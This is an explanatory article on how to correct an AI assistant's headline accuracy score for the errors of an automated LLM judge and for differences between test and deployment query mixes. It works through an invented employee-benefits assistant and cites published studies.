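# Correcting an AI system's accuracy score for judge error and for the queries it will meet in use

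## What a headline accuracy score measures

The accuracy of a question-answering AI system is the share of its answers that are correct. Evaluators estimate it by marking the system's answers to a set of test questions and calculating the share that are correct. The marking takes the most work. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) puts the human labour of marking five language models' feedback on 366 student programs at roughly 200 hours. Many evaluators therefore use a judge, an automated grader (usually a large language model, or LLM) that accepts or rejects each answer. The headline score is the share of test answers that the judge accepts.

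A headline score of 88.8% accuracy can't support a forecast that about 89 of every 100 answers staff receive will be right, though a manager will probably read it that way. The judge makes mistakes, and the test questions come in different proportions from the queries that users send. Correcting either problem requires estimates from a limited sample, so the corrected figure is uncertain too. Yet reporting raw scores without correction or confidence intervals is common practice, according to Fiedler (2026) in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*.

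### How a judge produces the score

The judge receives the question, the system's answer, marking instructions and usually some reference material, such as an official answer or the passages the system worked from, and returns a label. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, prints the instructions its judge followed for factual questions with a single answer. The judge labels each response as correct, incorrect or a refusal. A correct response must contain the right fact or an unambiguous synonym and must not also offer a conflicting one, so "maybe X or Y" fails even when X is right. A more lenient rule about hedging would have produced a higher headline score from the same answers.

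In that study a human annotator relabelled 50 outputs per model for each type of question and agreed with the judge on 98% to 100% of them. Short facts with known answers are about the easiest material for a judge to score. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) covers a harder case, a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. Its judge, GPT-5.4, scored answers from 0 to 2 using the same rubric as the human raters, and its prompt included three worked examples and the retrieved policy text. For correctness, the judge's average was 1.442 and the humans' was 1.240. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance with a maximum of 1, was only 0.144. For groundedness (whether the answer rests on the retrieved text), the averages were close, at 1.667 and 1.632, but kappa was only 0.400. Averages can match because errors in opposite directions cancel out, and those errors may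 not cancel on the next test.

In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to validate judges against human judgements on a representative sample. It also says that summary statistics such as mean accuracy are insufficient on their own.

### A constructed example: the benefits assistant

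Suppose an employer has an AI assistant that answers employees' questions about benefits. All figures in this example are invented. Before scoring any answers, the evaluator sorted the questions into three query types: routine look-ups, such as how many days of parental leave the plan allows; calculations, such as what happens to pension contributions when someone drops to four days a week; and exceptions, meaning awkward cases such as whether dental cover continues during a posting abroad.

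| Query type | Test questions | Share of test | Judge accepts | Deployment share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine look-ups | 1,400 | 70% | 94% (1,316) | 40% |
| Calculations | 400 | 20% | 80% (320) | 35% |
| Exceptions | 200 | 10% | 70% (140) | 25% |
| All | 2,000 | 100% | 88.8% (1,776) | 100% |

The deployment shares are the proportions of each query type the assistant will receive in use. The evaluator estimated them from 500 logged queries.

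There is also a calibration set of 300 answers that both humans and the judge have marked, so the judge's mistakes can be counted.

| Human mark | Answers | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 200 | 194 | 6 |
| Incorrect, exceptions | 40 | 22 | 18 |
| Incorrect, other query types | 60 | 18 | 42 |

Two thirds of these answers are correct, but that fraction is not an estimate of the assistant's accuracy. Evaluators building a calibration set may seek out incorrect answers, because a random sample from a fairly good system would contain few of them.

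### The judge errs

True accuracy is the share of answers that are correct by a declared human standard, which specifies who marks the answers, which source they mark against, and how they settle disagreements. If benefits specialists working from the plan documents would pass 850 of 1,000 answers, true accuracy is 85%, regardless of how the judge scored them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use essentially this definition and assume that human markers either agree or follow a fixed protocol when they don't.

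The word "declared" matters because human markers err as well. Suppose a specialist accepts an answer that quotes last year's allowance and the judge rejects it. The calibration set then counts the judge as wrong, although it was right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that, in general, error rates calculated from imperfect human marks measure the judge's agreement with the annotator, not with the truth. It also gives a correction for use when the human error rates are known and humans and judge err independently. Independence looks doubtful for benefits questions, where one badly drafted clause could mislead both.

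Two rates describe the judge's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, which here is 0.97 (194 of 200). Specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects, which is 0.60 (60 of 100). Specificity was 0.45 on exceptions (18 of 40) and 0.70 on the other types (42 of 60), so a calibration set with a different mix of incorrect answers would have given a different overall value.

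Youden's J puts the two rates into one number:

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

For the benefits judge, J is 0.97 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.57. This equals the share of correct answers that the judge accepts minus the share of incorrect answers that it accepts, 0.97 − 0.40. A judge that accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often has a J of zero, and a perfect judge has a J of one. Each one-point rise in true accuracy raises the headline score by J points on average, so with these error rates a ten-point rise would raise the score by only 5.7 points on average.

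Reporting only how often the judge and the humans agree can mislead, because agreement depends on how many of the answers are correct. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) explains that J doesn't, since sensitivity is measured only on correct answers and specificity only on incorrect ones. Jain and colleagues had 14 language models judge feedback on faulty Python programs, and most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall agreement stayed high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with the humans on about 91% of such items, but its J would be 0.21.

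*Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested question answering on statutes. Its judge agreed with the human raters on 88.3% of answers, slightly less than the hypothetical code judge, but its counts imply a sensitivity of 0.85, a specificity of 0.97 and a J of 0.82. The judge was too strict, accepting 62.1% of answers where humans accepted 72.0%. It sometimes failed answers that were factually consistent but underspecified.

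Judge error can push a headline score either way, though leniency seems to be the more common fault. *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small language models as judges, found that 60% to 65% of its three best judges' mistakes were accepting wrong answers. The direction also depends on the tested system's accuracy. A lenient judge inflates a weak system's score by accepting many of its wrong answers, but a very strong system gives so few wrong answers that the judge's occasional rejections of correct ones outweigh this effect. Lee and colleagues calculate the accuracy at which the two effects balance. For a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, the headline score is too high on average when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above.

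For the benefits judge's pooled rates, the balance point, where the headline score equals the true accuracy, is about 93%. If 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, the judge would accept, on average, 776 of the correct answers and 80 of the 200 wrong ones, giving a headline score of 85.6% when the true accuracy is 80%. If 980 were correct, it would accept about 959 of the 1,000 answers, and the score would be about two points too low.

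In one small case study, Fiedler measured J for two judges marking two models' answers to mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject benchmark. The values ranged from 0.09, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, to 0.67. A J of 0.57 is towards the better end of that range.

### The test mix differs from the deployment mix

Even with a perfect judge, the benefits score would be hard to use because the test's mix of queries differs from the mix in the logs. Routine look-ups make up 70% of the test but 40% of the logged queries. Exceptions, on which the judge accepts the fewest answers, make up 10% of the test but 25% of the logged queries. The headline score is an average that weights each type of query by its share of the test, and whoever assembled the test set those shares.

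Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, measured this kind of mismatch at the Warsaw University of Technology. They compared 1,851 questions that a language model had generated from a faculty's documents with 322 questions that students said they had recently needed answered. Class schedules accounted for 27.0% of the students' questions but 8.3% of the generated ones, while thesis procedures accounted for 1.2% and 6.3%. No single fixed page could answer 49% of the students' questions, because they needed live data or personal context or were too vague. Every generated question had a source because the model wrote it from the faculty's documents.

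The faculty's chatbot retrieves documents and then answers from them. Depending on the configuration, the right source appeared among its top five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions, but for only 53% to 55% of the student questions that had a source. These figures measure retrieval, not the accuracy of answers, so the size of the drop doesn't carry over to a headline score. The drop persisted after a control for topic, and it appeared in six of the seven largest topics that both sets shared. The students' questions averaged 6.8 words, while the generated ones averaged 15.7. Reweighting query types can correct a wrong mixture of types, but it can't correct for test questions that are easier than real ones of the same type.

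A benchmark's mix of easy and hard items can differ from the intended mix, just as its topics can. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) shows how the distance between the two mixes sets an upper bound on the distortion of scores and rankings.

### Every figure comes from a finite sample

The benefits evaluator has three samples: 2,000 test answers, 300 calibration answers and 500 logged queries. Fresh samples of the same sizes would have given somewhat different figures. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from one such sample to another. NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the simple version for a benchmark average, the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions. For a share $p$ of $n$ items this becomes

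$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.888$ and $n = 2{,}000$, the standard error of the headline score is about 0.7 percentage points. The logged share of exceptions, 25% of 500, has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The judge's specificity on exceptions is estimated from only 40 answers and has a standard error of nearly 8 points, so the true value could plausibly be 35% or 55%.

A lower bound turns a standard error into a cautious figure. The one-sided 95% lower bound is a limit computed so that, over many repetitions of the sampling, it would fall below the true value about 95% of the time. For a large sample, the evaluator subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the estimate. The headline score gives 88.8 − 1.645 × 0.7, or about 87.6%. (The more familiar two-sided 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way. An employer deciding whether to rely on the assistant is mostly worried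 about accuracy being lower than it looks, which is why a one-sided limit fits.)

That 87.6% is a bound on how often the judge would accept answers to questions like those in the test, not on true accuracy. Adding test questions would only make the estimate of the judge's acceptance rate more precise. Lee and colleagues simulated tests of 1,000 answers with an imperfect judge, 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. At all but a few levels, confidence intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy. Intervals that corrected for the judge's errors and allowed for the sampling error of a 200-answer calibration set contained it close to 95% of the time.

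NIST makes a related distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and accuracy on the broader universe of similar questions. An estimate for the broader universe needs a wider interval, because it must account for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. Even the wider interval applies only to questions in the same mix as the benchmark's, which for the benefits test means that 70% of queries are routine look-ups.

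### The order of the corrections

The evaluator should first correct for the judge's errors within each query type, using a formula that works back from the judge's acceptance rate to true accuracy, and then weight the corrected figures by the deployment shares. If the judge had the same error rates on every type, the order wouldn't matter, because the correction is linear. But the benefits judge catches 45% of wrong answers on exceptions and 70% elsewhere, so an evaluator who averaged the types first would have a single acceptance rate but no single specificity to correct it with. The evaluator must calculate the lower bound last, because both steps add sampling error and a low J magnifies the error from the first. Only after that does the employer have a figure for deciding what the assistant may do with each type of query.

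## Choosing the queries the score must speak for

The deployment shares in the constructed benefits example (40% routine look-ups, 35% calculations, 25% exceptions) come from particular employees over a particular period. Logs from another office, or from the month when staff choose next year's health plan, would have given different shares and so a different accuracy. Before calculating anything, the evaluator should therefore write down which answers the accuracy figure has to describe.

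### Writing the claim

For the benefits assistant, the claim could be:

> At least X% of the answers that release 4 of the assistant gives to UK employees between January and June 2027 will be correct. An answer is correct if two benefits specialists, working from the plan documents, would pass it. If they disagree, a third specialist decides.

The evaluator fills in X last. "Release 4" has to cover the language model, its instructions and the documents it searches, because a change to any of them can change the answers. If the supplier swaps the model in March, the claim no longer applies. "UK employees" leaves out the Dublin office, where the pension rules differ. Because the claim is about future dates but the logs are from the past, it also assumes that the mix of queries will stay the same. That assumption would be hard to defend if the logs covered a quiet autumn and the claim covered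 the first weeks of a new plan year.

Usage figures depend heavily on whose usage they describe. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) analysed 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The participants were recruited through a site for paid online micro-work and were paid to upload their complete ChatGPT histories. The conversations ran from December 2022 to February 2026, and a language model labelled each one as work, coursework or personal. Work accounted for 20.8% overall and coursework for 19.6%, and personal use was the majority in every country. Among the Indian participants the work share was 18.5%, against 27% in an OpenAI study of users worldwide. The authors think this difference is consistent with their sample being young and including many students. They also expect that office workers would show more work use,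 and of a different kind. An employer who used these shares to weight an office assistant's score would be weighting it by the queries of a different group of users.

The benefits claim is about single answers because those are what the judge marks, but it could have been about conversations or tasks. Suppose an employee asks three things in one conversation and each answer has a 90% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, all three answers will be right only 73% of the time. Errors in a conversation tend to come together, for instance when the assistant has misread the employee's situation at the start, so the real figure is probably between 73% and 90%. The figure for tasks would be different again, because an employee who notices a wrong answer and asks again may still file the right form.

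The choice also affects how queries divide into types. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) sorted each student prompt to ChatGPT into one of six categories, such as explaining a concept or drafting text. It also classified whole conversations: 49% were augmentation (roughly, helping the student do the work), 26% were automation (doing it for them), 18% were mixed and 7% were other. An evaluator who counts conversations needs a rule for the mixed ones.

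A claim about the share of answers that are correct needs a topic mix calculated over all queries, but it is easy to average over users by accident. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) averaged each user's mix of topics. That suits a study of people's well-being, but it gives someone who writes once a month the same weight as someone who writes hourly. Suppose a payroll manager sends 90 queries, 9 of them exceptions, and a new starter sends 10, 5 of them exceptions. Exceptions make up 14% of the queries, but the average of the two people's shares is 30%. Heavy users can make the two figures differ widely. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's participants included such users, with a median of 60 conversations each and a mean of 162.

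### Estimating the deployment shares

Once the claim is written, the evaluator knows which logs to draw from. The evaluator should first remove any queries that the project team sent while testing. A random sample across the whole logged period is better than the latest 500 queries, which might all come from one busy week. Each sampled query should keep the earlier turns of its conversation, because nobody can classify "and if I go part-time?" on its own.

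The evaluator must define the query types before seeing any scores. If she sees that the assistant does badly on part-time pensions and then moves those questions from calculations to exceptions, the score for calculations goes up although no answer has changed. Some of those failures were bad luck in that sample, so the new score will overstate how well the assistant handles the remaining calculations in the next batch. The definitions should also depend only on the query, because she has to apply them to logged queries whose answers nobody has marked.

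A ready-made list of query types can hide differences that matter. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used OpenAI's 24 topics, which OpenAI gathers into broader groups. One group, "Practical Guidance", covers questions about both symptoms and religious practice. They then used an algorithm to sort the conversations by similarity, which produced between 36 and 53 topics per country. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest topic in Pakistan, at 7.2% of conversations. An evaluator could sort an early batch of logs the same way, settle on the types, and then draw a fresh sample to estimate each type's share.

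Some queries will fit no type. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a Microsoft study, gave its classifier an "unclear" label for conversations that were uninterpretable or too general to place, such as a bare "hello". The classifier first read all of a user's conversations and wrote a short profile with guidelines for labelling them. A second stage then labelled each conversation. A profile helps with terse queries, but it may also bias the labels of unusual ones towards the user's usual type.

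People can sort 500 queries by hand, and in the constructed example they found 200 look-ups, 175 calculations and 125 exceptions. A language model usually sorts larger samples, and its mistakes change the share of each type. Exceptions are easy to mistake for look-ups when the complicating detail takes up only half a sentence. If a model had made that mistake with one exception in five, the share of exceptions would have fallen from 25% to 20% and the share of look-ups would have risen from 40% to 45%. The score would then have given too much weight to look-ups, the queries on which the judge accepts the most answers.

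To catch this, someone should label a random part of the sample by hand and count the classifier's errors in each direction. An agreement statistic such as kappa isn't enough, because it doesn't show which categories gained conversations at the expense of others. For example, *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) compared a model's labels with human ones on 100 random conversations and reported a respectable kappa of 0.715, but that figure leaves the direction of the errors unknown.

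Roy Chowdhury and Garimella give enough detail to show the direction of the model's errors. One of them labelled 194 conversations without seeing the model's labels. The model agreed with those labels 88% of the time on whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal use, with a kappa of 0.82. Of its roughly 23 errors, 15 were personal conversations that it labelled as work. Even if all the other errors were work conversations given another label, the model would have overstated the work share in that sample by at least three percentage points.

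A second classifier did worse. It sorted conversations by whether the user was asking for information, having a task done, or expressing feelings and reflections. It found 78% of the conversations that the human had labelled expressive (its recall), but only 35% of those it called expressive were so by the human's label (its precision). Labelled share times precision, and true share times recall, both equal the share of conversations that the classifier correctly called expressive. Therefore

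$$\text{true share} = \text{labelled share} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

The authors report that expressive conversations had grown to roughly a fifth of the total in each country, and they treat this labelled share as an upper bound. With these error rates, a labelled share of 20% implies a true share of about 9%, though this estimate is rough because precision changes with how common a category is.

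The published shares should come with the number of queries they are based on, the dates of those queries, how many were left unclassified and how many people sent them. Fifty queries from one employee give less information about the workforce than fifty queries from fifty employees, which is why Roy Chowdhury and Garimella resampled whole users when they calculated margins of error for differences between groups.

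### Frequent queries and costly queries

"The queries that matter" can mean the ones people send most often or the ones where a wrong answer does the most damage. An average accuracy should weight queries only by how often people send them. Suppose 1% of benefits queries ask whether life cover continues during unpaid leave. If the assistant got all of these wrong instead of all of them right, overall accuracy would be only one percentage point lower, but a family could lose a payout. The evaluator should therefore report accuracy on such queries separately. A test of 2,000 questions in deployment proportions would contain only about 20 of them, so the evaluator should write more, but keep their weight in the average at 1%.

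It is tempting to fold both considerations into one weight. Let $w_k$ be the deployment share of query type $k$, $c_k$ the cost of a wrong answer and $a_k$ the accuracy. Multiplying frequency by cost gives

$$\text{expected loss per query} = \sum_k w_k\, c_k\, (1 - a_k)$$

In another invented example, a wrong answer costs £20 for 99% of queries and £5,000 for the other 1%, and accuracy is 90% on both. The expected loss is £6.98 per query. If the developers raise accuracy on the costly 1% to 98%, the expected loss falls to £2.98, while average accuracy rises only from 90% to 90.08%. An employer deciding what to improve next should look at the expected loss rather than average accuracy.

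But the loss is an amount of money, and rescaling doesn't turn it into an accuracy. If the evaluator scales the products $w_k c_k$ to add up to one and uses them as weights to average the two accuracies, she gets 95.7%. A reader would take this to mean that about 4 answers in 100 are wrong, when about 10 are. The 95.7% is the share of the worst possible loss that the assistant avoids, and it changes whenever somebody revises the £5,000.

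### Equal weights and jagged performance

An evaluator who has no logs may give every query type the same weight, which looks neutral. Some well-known benchmarks do this, including BIG-bench, which averages over its 204 language tasks. Gans (2026) argues in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that such scores overstate the reliability users experience. "Jagged" describes systems that do well on one task and fail on a similar-looking one.

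The argument is theoretical. Gans places all possible tasks along a line and assumes that each task's correct answer is a number. The answers follow a random walk (Brownian motion), so neighbouring tasks have similar answers and distant ones may not. The AI system has the correct answers at scattered points and interpolates between them. Within a gap of length $X$ between two of these points, its expected squared error is zero at the ends, greatest in the middle, and $X/6$ on average, so the system is weakest in long gaps.

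Users' tasks arrive evenly along the line, so a gap four times as long receives four times as many tasks. A benchmark that gives each gap equal weight misses this. Gans compares it to a bridge built of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, where the long spans are the dangerous ones. The average span is 5 metres. Someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. In general,

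$$\frac{\text{expected squared error in use}}{\text{expected squared error on the benchmark}} = 1 + \text{CV}^2$$

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. For the bridge the ratio is 1.36. If the known points are scattered purely at random (a Poisson process), CV is 1 and the ratio is 2. Adding more points at random shortens the gaps but leaves the ratio at 2. An organisation that adopts the system as soon as the benchmark error looks tolerable would, on this model, be adopting too early for the people who have to use it.

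The result doesn't depend on purely random scattering, or even on a line. In a space with more dimensions, users still land more often in the large empty regions, though the exact factor may differ. The result does require the busiest domains to be the weakest. The model guarantees this by construction, since traffic and error both grow with the length of the gap. In practice, the busiest domains could easily be the strongest, because developers have good reason to work hardest on what people ask most. The benefits assistant, for example, seems to handle the most common queries best. Before any correction for judge error, its acceptance rate is 81.3% with equal weights on the three query types and 83.1% with the deployment shares, so equal weighting makes it look slightly worse than it should.

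The factor of 2 applies to expected squared error on numerical answers, so it doesn't mean that a benchmark error rate of 5% becomes 10% in use.

Gans's practical advice is sounder than the factor. Where usage logs exist, he recommends weighting each domain's score by its share of deployment. Where they don't, he suggests reporting how widely error rates vary across domains, which he concedes is a warning sign, not an estimate. For domains with very different stakes, he proposes weighting by stakes as well, but this has the same problem as expected loss. He also proposes reporting a separate figure for rare and serious failures beside the average, which avoids that problem.

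### What the logs leave out

Before launch there are no logs, but the evaluator can use emails and calls to the benefits team, run a pilot, or ask employees what they have recently needed to know, as Kucia and Gawlik asked students. The percentage of people who have ever asked about a topic would be a poor estimate of that topic's share of queries in use, because someone who asked once counts as much as someone who asks every day. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 47.0% of respondents had used ChatGPT for health and wellness advice and 35.3% for personal finances. Among the conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected, health topics made up 10.1% in India and 17.3% in Brazil, though the populations differ, so the comparison is rough.

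A different weakness of a pilot is that all its users are new. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first three active months of 449 users with their last three, typically 20 months later. The share of conversations labelled expressive rose by 13.7 points, and the share seeking information fell by 10.6. The classifier's poor precision makes the size of these changes uncertain, but the same people did seem to use the system differently once they were familiar with it.

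Users also learn what to avoid. In a later part of his paper, Gans models cautious users who give the system only the tasks they are confident it can do, and who see results only for those tasks. If a new version improves on tasks far from any they have tried, they never find out. Suppose an employee gets a bad answer about dental cover abroad and phones the benefits team next time. As queries like hers become scarce in the log, accuracy on the logged queries improves because people have stopped asking the hard ones. That accuracy fairly describes the answers the assistant gives, but it poorly predicts how well the assistant would answer everything employees need to know. Comparing the log with the benefits team's inbox would show which queries are missing. The evaluator would then have to test the assistant on those queries, since reweighting can't supply a type that the test lacks.

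Granting a permission can lead staff to submit queries they used to avoid. The users Gans describes become more willing to try similar tasks when the system does better than expected near the edge of what they trust. Announcing that the assistant may now answer exceptions unattended could have a much larger effect, because staff who used to phone would start typing instead. If exceptions doubled from 125 to 250 while the other queries stayed the same, their share would rise from 25% to 40%, and the bound that justified the permission would have been calculated for the old mix. Gans also points out that workers delegate to save themselves effort, so some of the added queries will probably be tasks the organisation would prefer they didn't delegate. The evaluator can recalculate the figure with a less favourable set of shares before granting a permission, and she should sample the logs again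 afterwards.

A new sample may look different because of a logging fault rather than a change in the users. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, simulated both possibilities for a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. They estimated the model's current F1 score, a measure of classification quality that runs from 0 to 1, by reweighting older cases to match the new data. When subscribers had become less active, the estimate was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming that nothing had changed. When a faulty database join had wrongly set half the activity records to zero, reweighting was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change. So if calculation queries suddenly vanish from the benefits log, the evaluator should check that the payroll portal is still passing on its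 queries before she changes any weights.

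## Measuring how often the judge is wrong

With the deployment shares settled, the benefits evaluator needs to know how often the judge accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. People have to mark some of the same answers as the judge to measure this. In the constructed example, they marked 300 answers and found that the judge had a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.60. The reliability of these two rates depends on which answers were in the calibration set and how carefully people marked them.

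### Building the calibration set

The answers should come from the release of the assistant that the accuracy claim covers. Writing wrong answers on purpose saves time, but a judge could catch those and still miss real mistakes. An invented mistake (400 days of parental leave, say) is usually easier to spot than a real one, which reads well and may quote the right document. The evaluator should also leave out any answers she used while adjusting the judge's instructions, because the judge will probably do better on those than on new ones.

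Two benefits specialists then independently check each answer against the plan documents and mark it. They shouldn't see the judge's verdict, because someone who sees "correct" beside a plausible answer will probably check it less carefully, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is. If the specialists disagree, a third decides, as the accuracy claim specifies. The evaluator keeps the two original marks as well as the final one, so that there is a record of how often specialists disagree.

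She also records the query type, how she chose the answer, and exactly what the judge returned. Sometimes the judge returns nothing usable. In the programming-feedback study by Jain and colleagues, 9.7% of the judges' verdicts were missing because fields in the output were missing or mismatched. When the researchers took a majority vote of their 14 judges, the largest error in any system's estimated accuracy was 14.8 percentage points. Repairing most of the missing verdicts cut it to 4.8. The evaluator therefore needs a rule for missing verdicts, such as rerunning the judge once and counting a second blank as a rejection, and she must apply the same rule to the test answers.

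### Random answers or extra wrong ones

The simplest calibration set is a random draw from the test answers. Suppose the assistant is right on 86% of the test questions. Then 300 random answers will contain about 300 × 0.14 = 42 wrong ones, and the whole estimate of specificity rests on those 42. If the true specificity is 0.60, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{42}} \approx 0.076$$

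so a 95% interval would run from roughly 45% to 75%. The constructed calibration set has the same number of answers but more wrong ones:

| 300 marked answers | Random draw | Constructed calibration set |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | about 258 | 200 |
| Incorrect answers | about 42 | 100 |
| Standard error of sensitivity | 1.1 points | 1.2 points |
| Standard error of specificity | 7.6 points | 4.9 points |

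The extra wrong answers cut the standard error of specificity by about a third and make the sensitivity estimate only slightly less precise. A random draw would also contain only about 30 exceptions in total, right or wrong, while the constructed set has 40 wrong ones. The best division of labels depends on how much each error rate contributes to the uncertainty of the final score.

Nobody knows which answers are wrong until someone has marked them, so the specialists would have to mark about 714 randomly chosen answers to find 100 wrong ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* mentions this screening work but leaves it out of its calculations of how much human labelling a judge saves.

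The estimate of the judge's specificity can be far too high if, as a shortcut, the specialists check a larger share of the rejected answers than of the accepted ones. Take 1,000 answers, of which 860 are correct and 140 wrong. The benefits judge would reject about 84 of the wrong ones and 26 of the correct ones. Suppose the specialists mark all 110 rejected answers and a random 110 of the 890 accepted ones. They will find 84 wrong answers among the rejected and about 7 among the accepted, so the judge appears to have rejected 84 of 91 wrong answers, a specificity of 92%. The true figure is 60% (84 of 140). Statisticians call this verification bias because the judge's verdict influenced which answers people checked.

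Weighting can correct the estimate. Each accepted answer in the specialists' sample represents about eight accepted answers (890 ÷ 110), so the 7 wrong ones represent about 57, and specificity is 84 out of 141, or 60% again. But the corrected estimate depends heavily on those 7 answers. If the specialists had found 4 or 10 instead, specificity would have come out at 72% or 51%.

It is safer to look for wrong answers without using the judge's verdicts. The evaluator could draw extra exceptions, as long as she draws at random within each query type and estimates the error rates by type. She could also ask the assistant how confident it is in each answer. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* found that models' stated confidence generally tracked their accuracy, although the models were often overconfident. If she drew only low-confidence answers, she would miss the assistant's confident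 mistakes, which may well be the ones that fool the judge. So she should draw some answers at every level of confidence and weight each level by its true share of all answers.

With a random draw, unlike an enriched set, the specialists' marks alone are enough to estimate the assistant's accuracy on the test questions, with a standard error of 2.0 points. They are also enough to estimate how often an accepted answer is right, which for this assistant would be about 94% of the time. The same calculation on the constructed calibration set gives 83% (194 of 234), only because a third of the answers in it are wrong.

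An evaluator can use an enriched set to estimate only the judge's sensitivity and specificity, unless they know each answer's chance of selection. Those two rates are enough to correct a headline score. Lee and colleagues show that a correction based on them still works when the share of correct answers differs between the calibration and test sets, as long as the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both. Several rival methods become biased when the shares differ.

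### Why percentage agreement misleads

Evaluators often describe a judge by the percentage of answers on which it agrees with humans, but this percentage can be high even if the judge can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A judge that accepts every answer would agree with the specialists on 86% of a random sample of the benefits assistant's answers, because 86% of the answers are correct. Its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0, so its J is zero. It would give every system a headline score of 100%.

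If $\theta$ is the share of correct answers in the sample,

$$\text{agreement} = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta) \times \text{specificity}$$

When most answers are correct, specificity matters little. The table adds a stricter judge, also hypothetical, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90.

| Judge | Agreement, random sample (86% correct) | Agreement, calibration set (67% correct) | J |
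|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 86% | 67% | 0 |
| Benefits judge | 92% | 85% | 0.57 |
| Stricter judge | 86% | 87% | 0.75 |

The stricter judge ranks first on the calibration set but looks no better than one that accepts everything on the random sample. Kappa also depends on the share of the assistant's answers that are correct. The benefits judge's kappa would be about 0.63 on the random sample, but if the assistant improved until 98% of its answers were correct, kappa would fall to about 0.37 with no change in the judge's error rates.

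*Balanced Accuracy*, by Collot and colleagues at Meta, argues for a different measure. It appeared in the industry track of EACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges as J does, but a judge that cannot tell right from wrong scores 0.5. The benefits judge scores 0.785. The paper's main argument is that evaluators use judges to compare systems, and a judge with a higher J preserves more of the true difference between two systems.

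In one of their cases, two judges looked for policy violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained one. Judge A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while judge B caught 47 and raised 69. Judge B agreed with the human labels more often (90% against 85%), but judge A had the higher J (0.61 against 0.49), which makes it better for measuring how common violations are. A team that has to read every flagged response might still prefer judge B, and the paper acknowledges that a single number can't settle such choices.

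The paper also simulates 100,000 choices among three judges, each followed by a ranking of five systems. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the best one for ranking 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the judge with the highest plain agreement. The judges' error rates were drawn uniformly between zero and one, so about half of the judges were worse than chance. Real candidates would rarely be that bad, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to them, although the algebra behind J doesn't depend on the simulation.

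J is itself an estimate. For the benefits judge its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.97 \times 0.03}{200} + \frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{100}} \approx 0.050$$

which gives a 95% interval of about 0.47 to 0.67. Specificity accounts for 94% of the variance. Fiedler recommends reporting J with its interval before trusting any corrected score. The lowest J in Fiedler's case study, 0.09 for a judge marking one model's biology answers, had an interval from −0.06 to 0.25.

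### What real judges miss

In the Singapore study, human experts had marked nearly 6,000 pieces of feedback from six language models. About 450 were invalid because the suggestion was wrong or referred to code that wasn't in the program. A judge that accepted every piece would have agreed with the experts on 92% of them.

Most of the 14 judges were close to that, since they caught so little of the invalid feedback. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the least valid feedback (83.8%). Those rates imply agreement of about 82%, ten points lower than a judge would get by accepting everything. But its J is 0.37, compared with 0.21 for a judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback.

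Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because they tended to miss the same invalid feedback. All 14 missed more than a quarter of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues did better by rejecting any item that at least 4 of the 14 judges rejected, which cut the largest error in a system's estimated accuracy to 2.8 percentage points. The rule still caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback. The estimates were close mainly because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected items nearly cancel when about 93% of the feedback is valid. For a system that was right 60% of the time, the same rule would give an estimated accuracy of about 85%.

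These were models from 2025 or earlier, marking one kind of task. Newer judges can still look better than they are. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Claude Sonnet 5 marked GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro questions and judged 84% of them correctly. GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so marking every answer as correct would have been almost as accurate.

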